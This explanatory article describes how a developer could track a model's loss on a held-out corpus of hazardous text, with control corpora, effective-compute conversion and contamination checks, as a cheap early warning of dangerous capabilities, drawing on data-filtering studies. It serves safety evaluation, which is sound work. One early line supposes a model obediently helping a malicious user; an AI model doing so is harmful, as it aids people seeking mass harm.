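# Loss on held-out hazardous text as an early warning during AI training

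## What the signal is and where the idea comes from

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of writing. In the process it acquires abilities that its developer did not individually choose, such as translation, programming and answering chemistry questions. A few of these abilities could help someone cause mass harm, particularly in fields such as virology and software exploitation, which means finding flaws in programs and turning them into attacks. Developers test their models for such abilities, but thorough tests are slow and expensive, and developers run them only a few times. Loss on held-out hazardous text is a proposed supplement to these tests. The developer collects writing from a sensitive field, keeps it out of the training data, and repeatedly measures during training how well the model predicts it. An unexpectedly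 fast improvement would be a reason to stop and test thoroughly.

### Predicting the next token

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, consists almost entirely of predicting text. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later stages turn it into an assistant that carries out requests. The main ones are instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, which uses scored attempts at tasks.

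Take the sentence "Penicillin stops bacteria from building a cell wall", cut off before its last word. Early in training a model might give "wall" a probability of 0.02 and put more weight on commoner continuations such as "phone". The surprise at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.02, which is about 3.9 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Halfway through training the probability might be 0.6 and the surprise 0.5 nats; at the end, 0.95 and 0.05 nats. The loss on a text is the average of these surprises over all its tokens:

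loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token T)]

T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, given the tokens before it. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. For example, if the model gives the tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative log probabilities add up to 4.6 nats and the loss is 1.15 nats per token.

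Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and so carries the same information on a different scale. The four-token passage has a perplexity of about 3.2, so the model's uncertainty at each token is roughly that of choosing among three equally likely tokens.

During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. The developer can compute a checkpoint's loss on any text by passing the text through the model once, with no training. The text has to be held out, meaning absent from the training data, because a model can memorise passages it has trained on, and a low loss on those would not show that the model knows the field they come from. A hazard corpus is a curated collection of held-out text from a field where expertise could enable mass harm. The developer would also keep a control corpus from a related harmless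 field, to separate progress in virology, say, from progress in reading scientific prose.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) warn against assuming that a model's better fit to a field's writing reflects the skills that its writers value. Their paper, *Paloma*, presents a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. They found that a single model could have a perplexity of 391,171 (12.9 nats) on one collection of academic papers and 14 (2.6 nats) on another that overlapped with it. They point out that such collections can differ in how their compilers processed the text, as well as in what the original authors wrote. A corpus of hazardous text would have the same weakness, and a carelessly compiled one could produce high losses that have nothing to do with danger.

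### Why capability evaluations come late

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could lead to severe harm, but does not assess the model's intent. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance when it obediently helps a malicious user.

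*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes four forms of these evaluations. Some are multiple-choice questions, and others are open-ended questions whose answers a person scores. In agent tasks, a model with software tools attempts activities that a real attack might require. Uplift trials, the most direct form, measure how far a person gets on a difficult task with the model's help.

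Tests of dangerous capabilities, except multiple-choice ones, take a good deal of skilled labour, much of it before testing begins. A threshold such as "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" is too vague to test until specialists have settled which weapons count and how much help matters. Nobody can ethically run the whole scenario, so the specialists must also design stand-in tasks. Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do through fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), better prompts, or more computing time per answer. This is called elicitation, and too little of it can make a model look far weaker than it is. The Google DeepMind paper cites work in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. It also says there is no clear point at which a developer has elicited enough.

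Another obstacle is that a base model halfway through pretraining does not reliably follow instructions, which rules out most agent tasks and uplift trials. Researchers can still give it multiple-choice questions by showing it a few solved examples and letting it continue the pattern, but weak models score barely above chance. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, work done at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested a medium-sized model on questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. It answered 33.7% correctly, where guessing yields 25%. A test on which the model scores so close to chance cannot show much of what happened earlier in training.

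Because of these costs, evaluations "can't be run constantly in practice", according to the Google DeepMind paper. Developers compensate with safety buffers by choosing a test result that should appear well before the dangerous threshold. They express the margin in months or in effective compute, which is the training compute that a reference model would need to do as well. Developers sometimes don't specify how often they will repeat the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, gave one policy a score of 0% for evaluation frequency because it promised testing on an "ongoing basis" without giving an interval.

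### Why the ordinary loss curve is no help

Developers do have one number that they can follow through the whole run, the loss on general text. It would seem natural to watch that. The trouble is that the general loss is a weighted average, and the weight of a hazardous field in it is tiny. With h for the share of hazardous tokens in the text,

average loss = h × (loss on hazardous text) + (1 − h) × (loss on everything else)

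Suppose that one token in 100,000 comes from the hazardous field, so that h is 0.00001. If the loss on that field falls by a full nat, a large improvement that would take its perplexity from 20 to 7.4, the average loss falls by h × 1, or 0.00001 nats. If the loss on everything else falls by 0.01 nats over the same stretch of training, the average falls by 0.01001 nats. It would have fallen by 0.01000 without any special progress in the hazardous field, and no developer would notice the difference on a chart.

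A larger general sample is a poor remedy. If one token in 100,000 is hazardous, a held-out set of a million tokens would contain about ten hazardous ones. Magnusson and colleagues studied how the variance of perplexity shrinks as the sample grows and chose a target of about 100,000 tokens for a single domain. To collect that many hazardous tokens, a developer would have to measure ten billion tokens of ordinary text. The hazard corpus solves the problem by including only hazardous text, which raises the hazardous share h from 0.00001 to 1.

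Magnusson and colleagues also found that the most frequent strings in the vocabulary account for most of the loss, so a good part of the score on any text, technical or not, comes from common words and punctuation. The loss on the rarer technical terms that reflect expertise may still change a great deal while the average over the corpus changes only a little.

Average loss can also hide progress when a model learns different skills at different times. A model often learns a skill abruptly, with a sharp drop in loss on the examples that need it, but many such drops at different moments add up to a smooth overall curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tested this on a small model that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. When they grouped individual examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups corresponded to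 digit positions. The skill of carrying a digit to the next column appeared only after they also split each loss change by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving. Arithmetic on a small model is very different from virology, but the experiment suggests that a single average over a hazard corpus could hide an important jump in ability, and that a developer would do well to track loss separately for each topic.

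### Who has proposed it

As of late 2026, no AI developer, government institute or regulator appears to have published a protocol for tracking loss on a hazard corpus. Some developers may well do it privately, since a developer that already computes loss on general text at every checkpoint could easily add a hazard corpus and would have no particular reason to announce it. Several related ideas have been published.

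The closest proposal is a short forum post, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023). It recommends that a developer with a new training method first train with much less compute than the previous best model used, then pause and compare both loss and abilities. Checks should become more frequent as the run approaches the level of that earlier model, with intervals that shrink exponentially after 10^22 computing operations, and an unexplained jump should halt the run automatically. The post describes loss and perplexity as "easy and cheap to test" and public benchmarks as harder, and puts tests for dangerous abilities in a separate category. However, it discusses loss on general text, not specifically hazardous text, and leaves open whether that loss predicts anything. Hillebrandt asks researchers to formalise the tests and find out.

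Researchers already wanted to foresee dangerous abilities. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urged large research groups to start scanning their models for hazardous capabilities and to develop tools that could anticipate sudden jumps. They also said researchers should check a detection method's sensitivity by planting a known hidden function in a model and seeing whether the method finds it, a test that is directly relevant to any warning signal. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommended that developers study weaker models for early signs before a large run, then evaluate for extreme risks at regular intervals during the run, with a pause as one possible response. Neither paper mentions using loss on hazardous text for this purpose.

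The idea of a quick screen that triggers a fuller test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose models lag behind the strongest. Such a company would run quick benchmarks, such as question sets on laboratory protocols or on spotting vulnerabilities in code, with alarm levels well below the scores of human experts. A model that reached any alarm level would go through a full evaluation, which the company would repeat whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or at least every six months. The template also calls for scaling laws, which are fitted curves that forecast how much more training compute would carry a model over a threshold. The proposal examined here is very close to METR's, but uses loss on a hazard corpus in place of the benchmarks. METR did not make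 that substitution, and it cautions that even simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. European policy is similar in general terms. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits providers to "light-touch evaluations" as part of continuous risk management.

The measurement comes from research on data filtering, in which developers remove writing on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, needed to know whether their filter worked on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a proxy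 domain, a harmless field that stands in for a hazardous one. Because the smaller models were too weak for medical benchmarks to be informative, they measured loss on held-out medical articles "as a proxy for capability". They also measured loss on biology papers to check that neighbouring knowledge had survived. The medical articles and biology papers served the same roles as the hazard corpus and control corpus. Part of their method altered the loss calculation during training, which biased the loss in the method's favour, so they also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models with multiple-choice and free-response questions.

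Filtering studies that dealt with weapons knowledge measured it with tests rather than loss. Chen and colleagues recorded perplexity for ordinary prose and for code, but they used multiple-choice questions for weapons-related knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered dual-use biology out of the training data, used a proxy test of biothreat knowledge. Chen and colleagues did try using loss on hazardous documents to sort them. They gave a "canary" model extra exposure to harmful material and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did, but they chose a different classifier for the final filter. The researchers who used loss to measure capability worked on medicine, so using it to track weapons knowledge assumes that their evidence carries over.

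### Cheap, continuous and early

The case for the signal rests on three claims, and each could fail separately.

The easiest claim to accept is that the loss takes little work to measure once the corpus exists. A pass over a few hundred thousand tokens needs no graders, volunteers or prompt engineering. Assembling the corpus is harder because an expert has to choose the texts. The finished collection is also a concentrated file of sensitive material.

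A developer can compute the loss at every checkpoint, since a base model can predict text without instruction tuning. The loss is also graded, whereas many tests give only a pass or a fail. The Google DeepMind paper says evaluations should ideally "capture gradual improvements". Even if the curve is smooth, developers need to calibrate the loss against real test scores to know whether a given change means anything.

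The signal would be worth having if it came early, but this is the least certain claim about it. Hillebrandt says that loss improves early and abilities lag behind. This could happen in a task of ten steps, all of which must go right. If the probability of getting each step right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss per step falls from 0.69 to 0.22 nats, while the chance of finishing the task rises only from 0.1% to 11%. A further rise to 0.95 lowers the loss by another 0.17 nats and raises the chance to 60%. Most of the fall in loss comes before most of the success, but a developer who did not know the number of steps could not tell from the loss curve when the task becomes feasible. The calculation also assumes that the loss covers the steps of the task itself, whereas a hazard corpus consists of writing about a field. The lead time is the interval between a warning from the loss and the point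 when a capability evaluation would show the ability. It depends on how closely skill at predicting that writing tracks skill at the work.

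## How loss on a held-out hazardous corpus is measured

Before anyone can check how closely prediction tracks skill, the developer needs a loss figure that is comparable across checkpoints. Without a published protocol, the developer would have to adapt methods that researchers worked out on web pages, source code and medical articles. Some seemingly minor choices in the method can shift the loss by a few hundredths of a nat, which is enough to change how it should be interpreted.

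### Choosing and cleaning the documents

The developer first decides which topics belong to the field. For medicine, Rathi and Radford included diagnosis, medical devices, virology and medical genetics, and left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They based these choices mostly on the topics in the medical exams they used as tests, so the loss and the test scores covered roughly the same knowledge. A developer with a biosecurity evaluation could choose documents in the same way, although who may hold them is a separate problem.

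In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) set rules for a corpus of computer code that would also apply to hazardous text. The text must be absent from the training data of every model being compared. No model may have written or edited any of it, since such text favours some model families over others. The corpus should also cover the field broadly and be free of errors and junk, which raise the loss for reasons unrelated to ability.

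The first two rules conflict. The easiest way to find unseen text is to take the newest, but the newest text is also the most likely to include machine-written prose. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used recent text to measure 31 public models, taking web pages, code and mathematics papers from mid to late 2023. Xuyang and colleagues collected code repositories created between May and November 2024, and built a second corpus from a company's internal code, which three senior developers reviewed by hand. In biology, the nearest equivalent to internal code would be unpublished laboratory protocols.

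Within the field, the developer should draw the same number of tokens from each topic, because a purely random draw would leave the small topics with almost no text. Magnusson and colleagues sampled equally from each domain, adding whole documents until each domain reached its target. They note that domains made up of books ended up with only a few dozen documents, too few to represent the variety of the writing, so many short papers are better than a few long manuals.

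The next step is to remove copies. A document that appears twice in the corpus counts twice, which is a minor problem, but a document that also appears in the training data can ruin the measurement. To find such overlap, Magnusson and colleagues stored the paragraphs of their test text in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for quickly checking whether a string has been seen before, and compared all the training data with it. They ignored paragraphs shorter than about 13 words, because short strings recur by chance, and dropped a whole training document if any of its paragraphs matched. This removed between 0.002% and 2.753% of the documents in six training collections, a small enough share that most developers could accept it.

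Exact matching misses a copy with a corrected typo or different line breaks. Magnusson and colleagues did not apply it to code, because code consists of short lines that many programs share. A corpus on software exploitation would therefore need another method. Xuyang and colleagues used MinHash to find old code that had resurfaced in new repositories. MinHash reduces each document to a short fingerprint and finds pairs with similar fingerprints.

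The matching should remove only copies of the corpus. Other papers about the same experiments should stay in the training data if the developer would ordinarily have used them, because the loss is meant to reflect what the model learns from them.

### Building a matched control corpus

Rathi and Radford chose biology papers as the control closer to medicine and a mix of papers from physics, mathematics and philosophy archives as the more distant one. They used a language model to remove medical documents from the controls and non-medical documents from the medical set.

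Subject should be the only important difference between the hazard corpus and the control corpus. Magnusson and colleagues found that perplexity was closely related to document length in three collections of posts from fringe internet forums. Short posts had high perplexity, and long threads had low perplexity because they gave the model more context. A hazard corpus of long review articles and a control corpus of abstracts would differ in the same way, whatever the model had learned. Formatting can matter even more. One of their models had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers full of LaTeX, a typesetting code that its training data apparently lacked.

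One way to avoid such accidents is to pair each hazardous document with a harmless one of similar length, age and source, and to put both through the same text-cleaning software.

### Context, windows and checkpoints

A model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. Models usually predict the next token better when they can see more of the preceding text, so Huang and colleagues gave every model the same window of 1,900 tokens. Their benchmark questions all fit in this window, and a longer one would have lowered the loss without making any model better at answering them.

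Documents longer than the model's context window must be split before they can be scored. Cutting them into separate pieces, as Magnusson and colleagues did, takes the least compute, but the first tokens of each piece then have almost no context, which raises their loss. The alternative is a sliding window. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens long and moves forward 500 at a time. The model first reads tokens 1 to 2,000, and the developer scores all of them. The model then reads tokens 501 to 2,500, but the developer scores only the last 500, and so on to the end. Each token is scored once, and every token after the first window has at least 1,500 tokens of context. Xuyang and colleagues also moved their window by a quarter of its length, while Huang and colleagues moved theirs by 512 tokens.

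Each document should go through the model separately. Training software often packs several documents into one input, and reusing it for measurement lowers the loss because one virology paper helps the model predict the next. Magnusson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that, with packed documents, the error in the estimated loss no longer shrinks predictably as the sample grows.

The developer then runs the same inputs through every checkpoint. Magnusson and colleagues recommend comparing checkpoints from different runs at the same fraction of each run. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters, towards the end of a run, and the loss falls as they do so. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run can therefore look worse than a finished model that used the same compute. A developer should also look at several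 neighbouring checkpoints before drawing a conclusion, because one of Magnusson and colleagues' models got worse on several collections at its final checkpoint, shortly after a spike in its training loss.

The series ends when pretraining ends. Huang and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because they have learned to predict answers to requests and no longer predict arbitrary text in the same way.

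### From token surprises to one number

The developer now has a surprise for every token in the corpus. Averaging the surprises within each document gives that document's loss, and the loss on the corpus is the average over its D documents:

corpus loss = (1/D) × [loss of document 1 + … + loss of document D]

Averaging the loss over documents stops long ones from dominating. For example, a corpus might contain one 50,000-token dissertation with a loss of 2.0 nats and 50 papers of 1,000 tokens, each with a loss of 2.6. If the developer pools all the tokens, the dissertation makes up half the corpus and the loss is 2.30. If the developer averages over documents, the dissertation is one of 51 and the loss is 2.59. Either rule is defensible, but the developer has to choose one before the run and keep to it.

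The loss per token has a flaw when models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Take a passage of 1,000 characters. One tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens, and the model's loss is 2.0 nats per token. Another splits it into 200 longer tokens, and a second model's loss is 2.5. The total surprise is 500 nats in both cases, so the two models predicted the passage equally well, although the second appears to be half a nat worse. Bits per character removes this effect by dividing by something that belongs to the text:

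bits per character = −(1/M) × [log₂ p(token 1) + … + log₂ p(token T)] = (loss ÷ ln 2) × (T ÷ M)

M is the number of characters and T the number of tokens. Both models in the example score 0.72 bits per character. The loss alone is enough to compare checkpoints of a single run on the same text with the same tokenizer, because T ÷ M is constant. Magnusson and colleagues use bits per byte, which works in the same way.

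A small discrepancy remains because a model could spell the same word with several token sequences and the formula counts only one. According to work cited by Magnusson and colleagues, the difference is typically less than 0.5%, which is up to about 0.01 nats on a loss of 2.3 nats.

### The error bar

The corpus is a sample of the field's writing, and another sample would have given a slightly different loss. Tokens in the same document share a subject and an author, so the document is the sensible unit for estimating the error:

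standard error = s ÷ √D

Here s is the standard deviation of the document losses. With 400 documents and s = 0.4 nats, the standard error is 0.02 nats.

Huang and colleagues measured this kind of error. They drew three samples of 131 million characters from a larger pool of web text, and each model's score varied by about 0.002 bits per character between samples, or about 0.006 nats per token if a token is four characters long. A hazard corpus would be far smaller. Magnusson and colleagues found that the variance of perplexity is inversely proportional to the sample size, which implies an error of about 0.04 nats per token for a corpus of three million characters, about the size at which Huang and colleagues' results settled.

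Most of this error cancels out when the developer compares checkpoints on the same documents, because a hard document is hard for both. Suppose the loss on the 400 documents falls by an average of 0.05 nats between two checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across documents. The standard error of the average fall is 0.06 ÷ √400, or 0.003 nats. The developer can therefore measure precisely how much better the model predicts these 400 documents, even if the loss is a poor estimate of how well it predicts virology in general.

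### Common words and boilerplate

The average loss on a corpus can have a small error bar and still measure the wrong thing. Common words account for much of the average because they occur so often, even though each is easy to predict. In one collection of web text, Magnusson and colleagues traced about half of the total loss to 5% of the strings in a model's vocabulary. Specialised documents also contain plenty of ordinary prose. When Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens in documents that their classifier had judged to be medical, only about half of the tokens were medical.

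Some of the clutter is easy to remove. Xuyang and colleagues stripped copyright headers and metadata from their company code. In scientific papers, the equivalents are licence notices, lists of affiliations and bibliographies. Common words are harder, since they run through every sentence. The developer can leave them in place as context and give them less weight in the score:

weighted loss = [w₁ × (−ln p(token 1)) + … + w_T × (−ln p(token T))] ÷ (w₁ + … + w_T)

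This is the ordinary loss when all weights equal 1, and the loss on expert-marked passages alone when those passages have weight 1 and everything else has weight 0. Suppose that 5% of the tokens carry specialist content, and the loss on them falls by 0.5 nats while the loss on the rest doesn't change. The ordinary loss falls by 0.025 nats, barely more than the standard error of 0.02 in the example above. The weighted loss falls by the full 0.5 nats. Because it averages over a twentieth as many tokens, its standard error might be √20, or about 4.5, times larger, but the drop would still be more than five times that error.

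Having experts label hazardous tokens is expensive, and their labels would identify the most dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford automated the labelling for medical text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found 600 features with medical descriptions. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. They used the labels to remove unrelated tokens from their test texts. The labels were noisy, and a virology corpus would need features that separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology, a finer distinction than separating medicine from everything else.

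Another option is to average the loss for each string in the vocabulary, then average those results with equal weight. This would make rare technical terms count for much more, but the loss on them is erratic. When Magnusson and colleagues compared a model of 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion, the smaller model was better at predicting between 8.5% and 32.1% of the strings, depending on the collection, and its advantage was most common among rare strings. A score based on rare strings could therefore get worse as a model improved. A developer could sensibly report both the ordinary loss and a weighted version.

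### Three readings of the same measurement

The simplest measure is the raw loss on the corpus. It falls during almost every training run, because a model that gets better at predicting English text also gets better at predicting virology text, so a fall is not a warning by itself.

The hazard-control gap subtracts that general progress:

gap = hazard loss − control loss

Suppose the hazard loss falls from 2.60 to 2.35 nats between two checkpoints, while the control loss falls from 2.40 to 2.25. The gap between them narrows from 0.20 to 0.10. The hazard loss fell by 0.25 nats and the control loss by 0.15, so 0.10 nats of the improvement is specific to the hazardous field.

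The subtraction assumes that the two losses would otherwise fall together, which they seldom do. As Magnusson and colleagues trained their models from 20 billion to 150 billion tokens, the loss in the most improved domain typically fell about 1.6 times as fast as in the least improved one. When they compared models of different sizes, the difference was about twofold. The gap can therefore widen or narrow during an ordinary run, so the developer needs the gap from earlier runs for comparison. The gap also fails to show when a model becomes dangerous in virology by becoming good at biology as a whole, because both losses then fall together.

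Effective compute avoids that blind spot by converting the hazard loss into an amount of training compute. Rathi and Radford trained reference models of increasing size on unfiltered data and plotted their loss against training compute on log-log axes. To interpret another model's loss, they found the point on the reference line with the same loss and read off the compute.

An invented reference curve shows how the conversion behaves:

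L = 1.5 + C^(−0.1)

L is the loss on the hazard corpus. C is compute, in units of the amount that brings the reference model to a loss of 2.50. The 1.5 is a floor, the surprise that would remain after unlimited training. Solving for C gives

C = (L − 1.5)^(−10)

A loss of 2.30 gives 0.8^(−10), or about 9.3, so the model predicts hazardous text as well as a reference model trained with 9.3 units of compute. If the true loss is 2.32, the estimate should be about 7.3, and if it is 2.28, about 12. An error of 0.02 nats, less than 1% of the loss, therefore changes the estimate by roughly a quarter either way. The same error changes the estimate more as the loss approaches the floor.

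| Measured loss | Effective compute | If the true loss is 0.02 higher | If the true loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 2.30 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 12 |
| 2.10 | 165 | 119 | 232 |
| 1.90 | 9,500 | 5,900 | 15,900 |

On this curve, the fourfold increase that METR uses as a trigger for repeating evaluations lowers the loss from 2.30 at 9.3 units to about 2.20. An error of 0.02 nats is about a fifth of that drop.

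Real models show the same pattern. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained models of 8 billion parameters on different amounts of text and measured their average perplexity on 11 collections unlike the training data. Perplexity was 18.5 after 10 billion tokens, 12.8 after 30 billion, 10.6 after 100 billion and 10.1 after 300 billion. Converted to losses, the first tripling of the data lowered the loss by 0.37 nats and the last by only about 0.05. An error of 0.02 nats therefore corresponds to about 6% more or less training between 10 and 30 billion tokens, and to almost 60% between 100 and 300 billion. On held-out text from the same source as the training data, the last tripling still lowered the loss by 0.17 nats, so the size of the problem depends on the corpus.

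The conversion is also unreliable beyond the strongest reference model. A power law with no floor can match the invented curve at losses of 2.50 and 2.30, but at a loss of 2.10 it gives 106 units of compute where the invented curve gives 165. This problem often affects new frontier models, because the developer has trained nothing stronger to compare them with.

Effective compute can differ greatly from the compute a developer used. Lu and Liu trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with distillation, in which a model learns partly by imitating the predictions of another model, called the teacher. With the best teacher, the model's perplexity on unfamiliar collections was about 9% lower than without one, roughly matching ordinary training on 80 to 100 billion tokens. A regulator counting the run's computing operations would miss this improvement, but it would show up in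 the loss.

### What a measurement costs

Suppose the hazard corpus and the control corpus each contain a million tokens, and the sliding window passes each token through the model four times. One measurement then processes 8 million tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Magnusson and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens, which takes as much computation as reading 450 billion. One measurement would add about 1/56,000 to the computation for such a run, and a hundred would add about 0.18%.

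The share of compute spent on these measurements hardly depends on the size of the model, since a larger model increases the compute for training and for reading the corpus in about the same proportion. The share does depend on the length of the run. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, a hundred measurements would together use about 1/56,000 of the training compute.

The reference curve takes much more compute. Training four reference models with 1/10, 1/30, 1/100 and 1/300 of the main run's compute would add about 15% to the compute used. A developer could avoid most of this by using its older models, but those models may have trained on documents that are now in the hazard corpus.

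### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of corpus documents in the training data, lowers the loss just as learning the subject does, and the two effects cannot be told apart from the corpus average. Magnusson and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on near-duplicates of some documents had perplexities several points lower on those documents than models trained without the near-duplicates.

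A few leaked documents can substantially raise the estimate of effective compute. Suppose 1% of the hazard corpus is also in the training data, in so many copies that the model has memorised it, and the loss on those documents falls from 2.3 nats to 0.3. The average loss on the corpus then falls by 0.02 nats, which raises effective compute from 9.3 to 12 on the invented curve. If 5% of the corpus leaks, the average falls by 0.10 nats and effective compute reaches 35, almost enough to set off METR's trigger.

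Filtering before training is the best protection against contamination, but a developer can also look for it afterwards. Huang and colleagues used a method called Min-K% Prob, which takes the 20% of tokens in each text that the model rated least likely and averages the loss on them. Even a knowledgeable model should have a high loss on arbitrary details, such as a surname or a catalogue number, unless it has memorised the text. An unusually low score therefore suggests that the model was trained on the text. On two sets of mathematics problems, the Min-K% Prob scores of the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were so much lower than those of other models that Huang and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. The score is informative mainly in comparison with other models, since a stronger model will have a lower loss on almost any text.

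When a model learns a subject, its loss tends to fall a little on many documents, whereas memorisation produces a very large fall on a few. If the average loss has dropped but the median has hardly moved, the developer should read the documents that improved most. It also helps to include documents the model cannot have seen, such as those written after the training data was collected. If loss falls on the older documents but not on the new ones, the model may have memorised some of the older ones, though the field may also have moved on to new topics.

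If the developer has recorded the order of the training data, as Magnusson and colleagues recommend, it can check whether a fall in loss came from copies of held-out documents in that data. To do this, it searches everything the model read between the checkpoint before the fall and the one after it. If it finds any copies, it can drop the affected documents from the held-out corpus and recompute the loss for all earlier checkpoints, which takes very little compute.

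A contaminated reading is useless as a measure of the model's general progress in the field, but it still deserves attention because it means the model has trained on text that experts chose for its danger.

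## Whether the loss responds when a model gains or lacks domain knowledge

Researchers can test whether loss follows knowledge by training two models that differ mainly in how much of their training data covers one field, then comparing their loss on held-out text from that field. Three studies of ways to keep knowledge out of models include such experiments, although they were not designed to test an early warning. The fields were medicine, biology and Spanish, and the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters.

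### Medicine removed from web pages

Rathi and Radford trained several series of models, each ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained one series on all of the text. For the others, they used a classifier to identify medical material and handled it in one of three ways. Document filtering dropped every document the classifier judged medical. Loss masking kept medical tokens as context but never trained the model to predict them. Token removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. Their medical articles came from PubMed, a database of medical research, and their biology papers from bioRxiv, an archive of manuscripts.

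Filtering raised the loss on medical articles, and the effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The equivalent ordinary model would therefore have about 22 million parameters for token removal and about 330 million for document filtering. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 1/7,000 figure seems to rely on extrapolation, and it is safer to read it as "thousands of times less compute" than as a precise result.

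Document filtering had a smaller effect because it let more medical text through. About 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier removed only 18% of all documents, so many pages with a few medical sentences stayed in the training data. The loss on PubMed articles reflected this difference.

Loss on medical text could exaggerate how little a model knows if the model was trained with loss masking, a problem Rathi and Radford describe by calling the loss "privileged". Such a model is never trained to predict "catheter", so it gives the word a low probability and has a high loss on medical text. However, its training data still includes sentences containing "catheter", and it may have learned something from them. For this reason, the researchers also tested their largest models on questions.

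On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Their scores on science and other subjects did not noticeably fall, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. Models trained with token filtering did worse than the document-filtered model on the American licensing exam and on a broader set of medical questions, which matches their ranking by loss. Another language model judged answers to open questions that people commonly type into search engines. The token-filtered models' answers were correct 10 times less often than the ordinary model's by one figure in the paper, and up to 20 times less often by another. Asked how adults get botulism, the ordinary model described contaminated food, while a model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Document filtering worsened both the answers and the loss less than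 token filtering did.

The exam scores therefore agree with the loss on both the direction of the change and the ranking of the methods. The loss was more informative, though, because both kinds of filtering pushed exam scores close to chance, while the loss still distinguished a 30-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one.

### Biology removed from Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million. The researchers held out 5,000 articles from each subject and compared an ordinary model with three others. For one, a weak filter removed biology articles from the training data. For another, a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The last used Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM),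 which reserved a small part of the network for biology, let the labelled biology articles change only that part, and set it to zero after training.

The loss on biology articles rose in all three cases. A reference curve from four ordinary models converts these losses to effective compute. On biology, the weak filter left the model with 5% of the ordinary model's effective compute, the strict filter with 4%, and SGTM with 1%. The two filters caused slowdowns of 20 and 25 times, not far from the 30 times that Rathi and Radford found for document filtering on a different subject and with different training data. When Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military topics instead of biology, the three methods compared similarly.

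Setting part of a network to zero can raise the loss for reasons other than lost knowledge. If this leaves one token in every hundred with a probability of 10^-12, the loss on that token is 27.6 nats, which adds about 0.28 nats to the average even when the model predicts the other 99 as well as before. To guard against this, Shilov and colleagues corrected the logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities for the next token. They fitted one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score in every context. This correction can make "enzyme" more likely overall, but it can't help the model tell which sentences call for the word. The fit weighted the loss on other subjects 100 times as heavily as the loss on biology, to keep the correction from improving predictions on biology by worsening them elsewhere.

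SGTM moderately raised the corrected loss on many biology tokens, and the higher average did not come from a small group of extreme values. That is the pattern to expect when a model knows less about a subject in general.

### Articles and answers side by side

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine and FineWeb-Edu, with models of 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. In a check on labelled documents, this caught 99% of the medical ones. They also applied suppression to some models, interrupting training every 50 steps for one update that pushed the model to predict medical documents worse.

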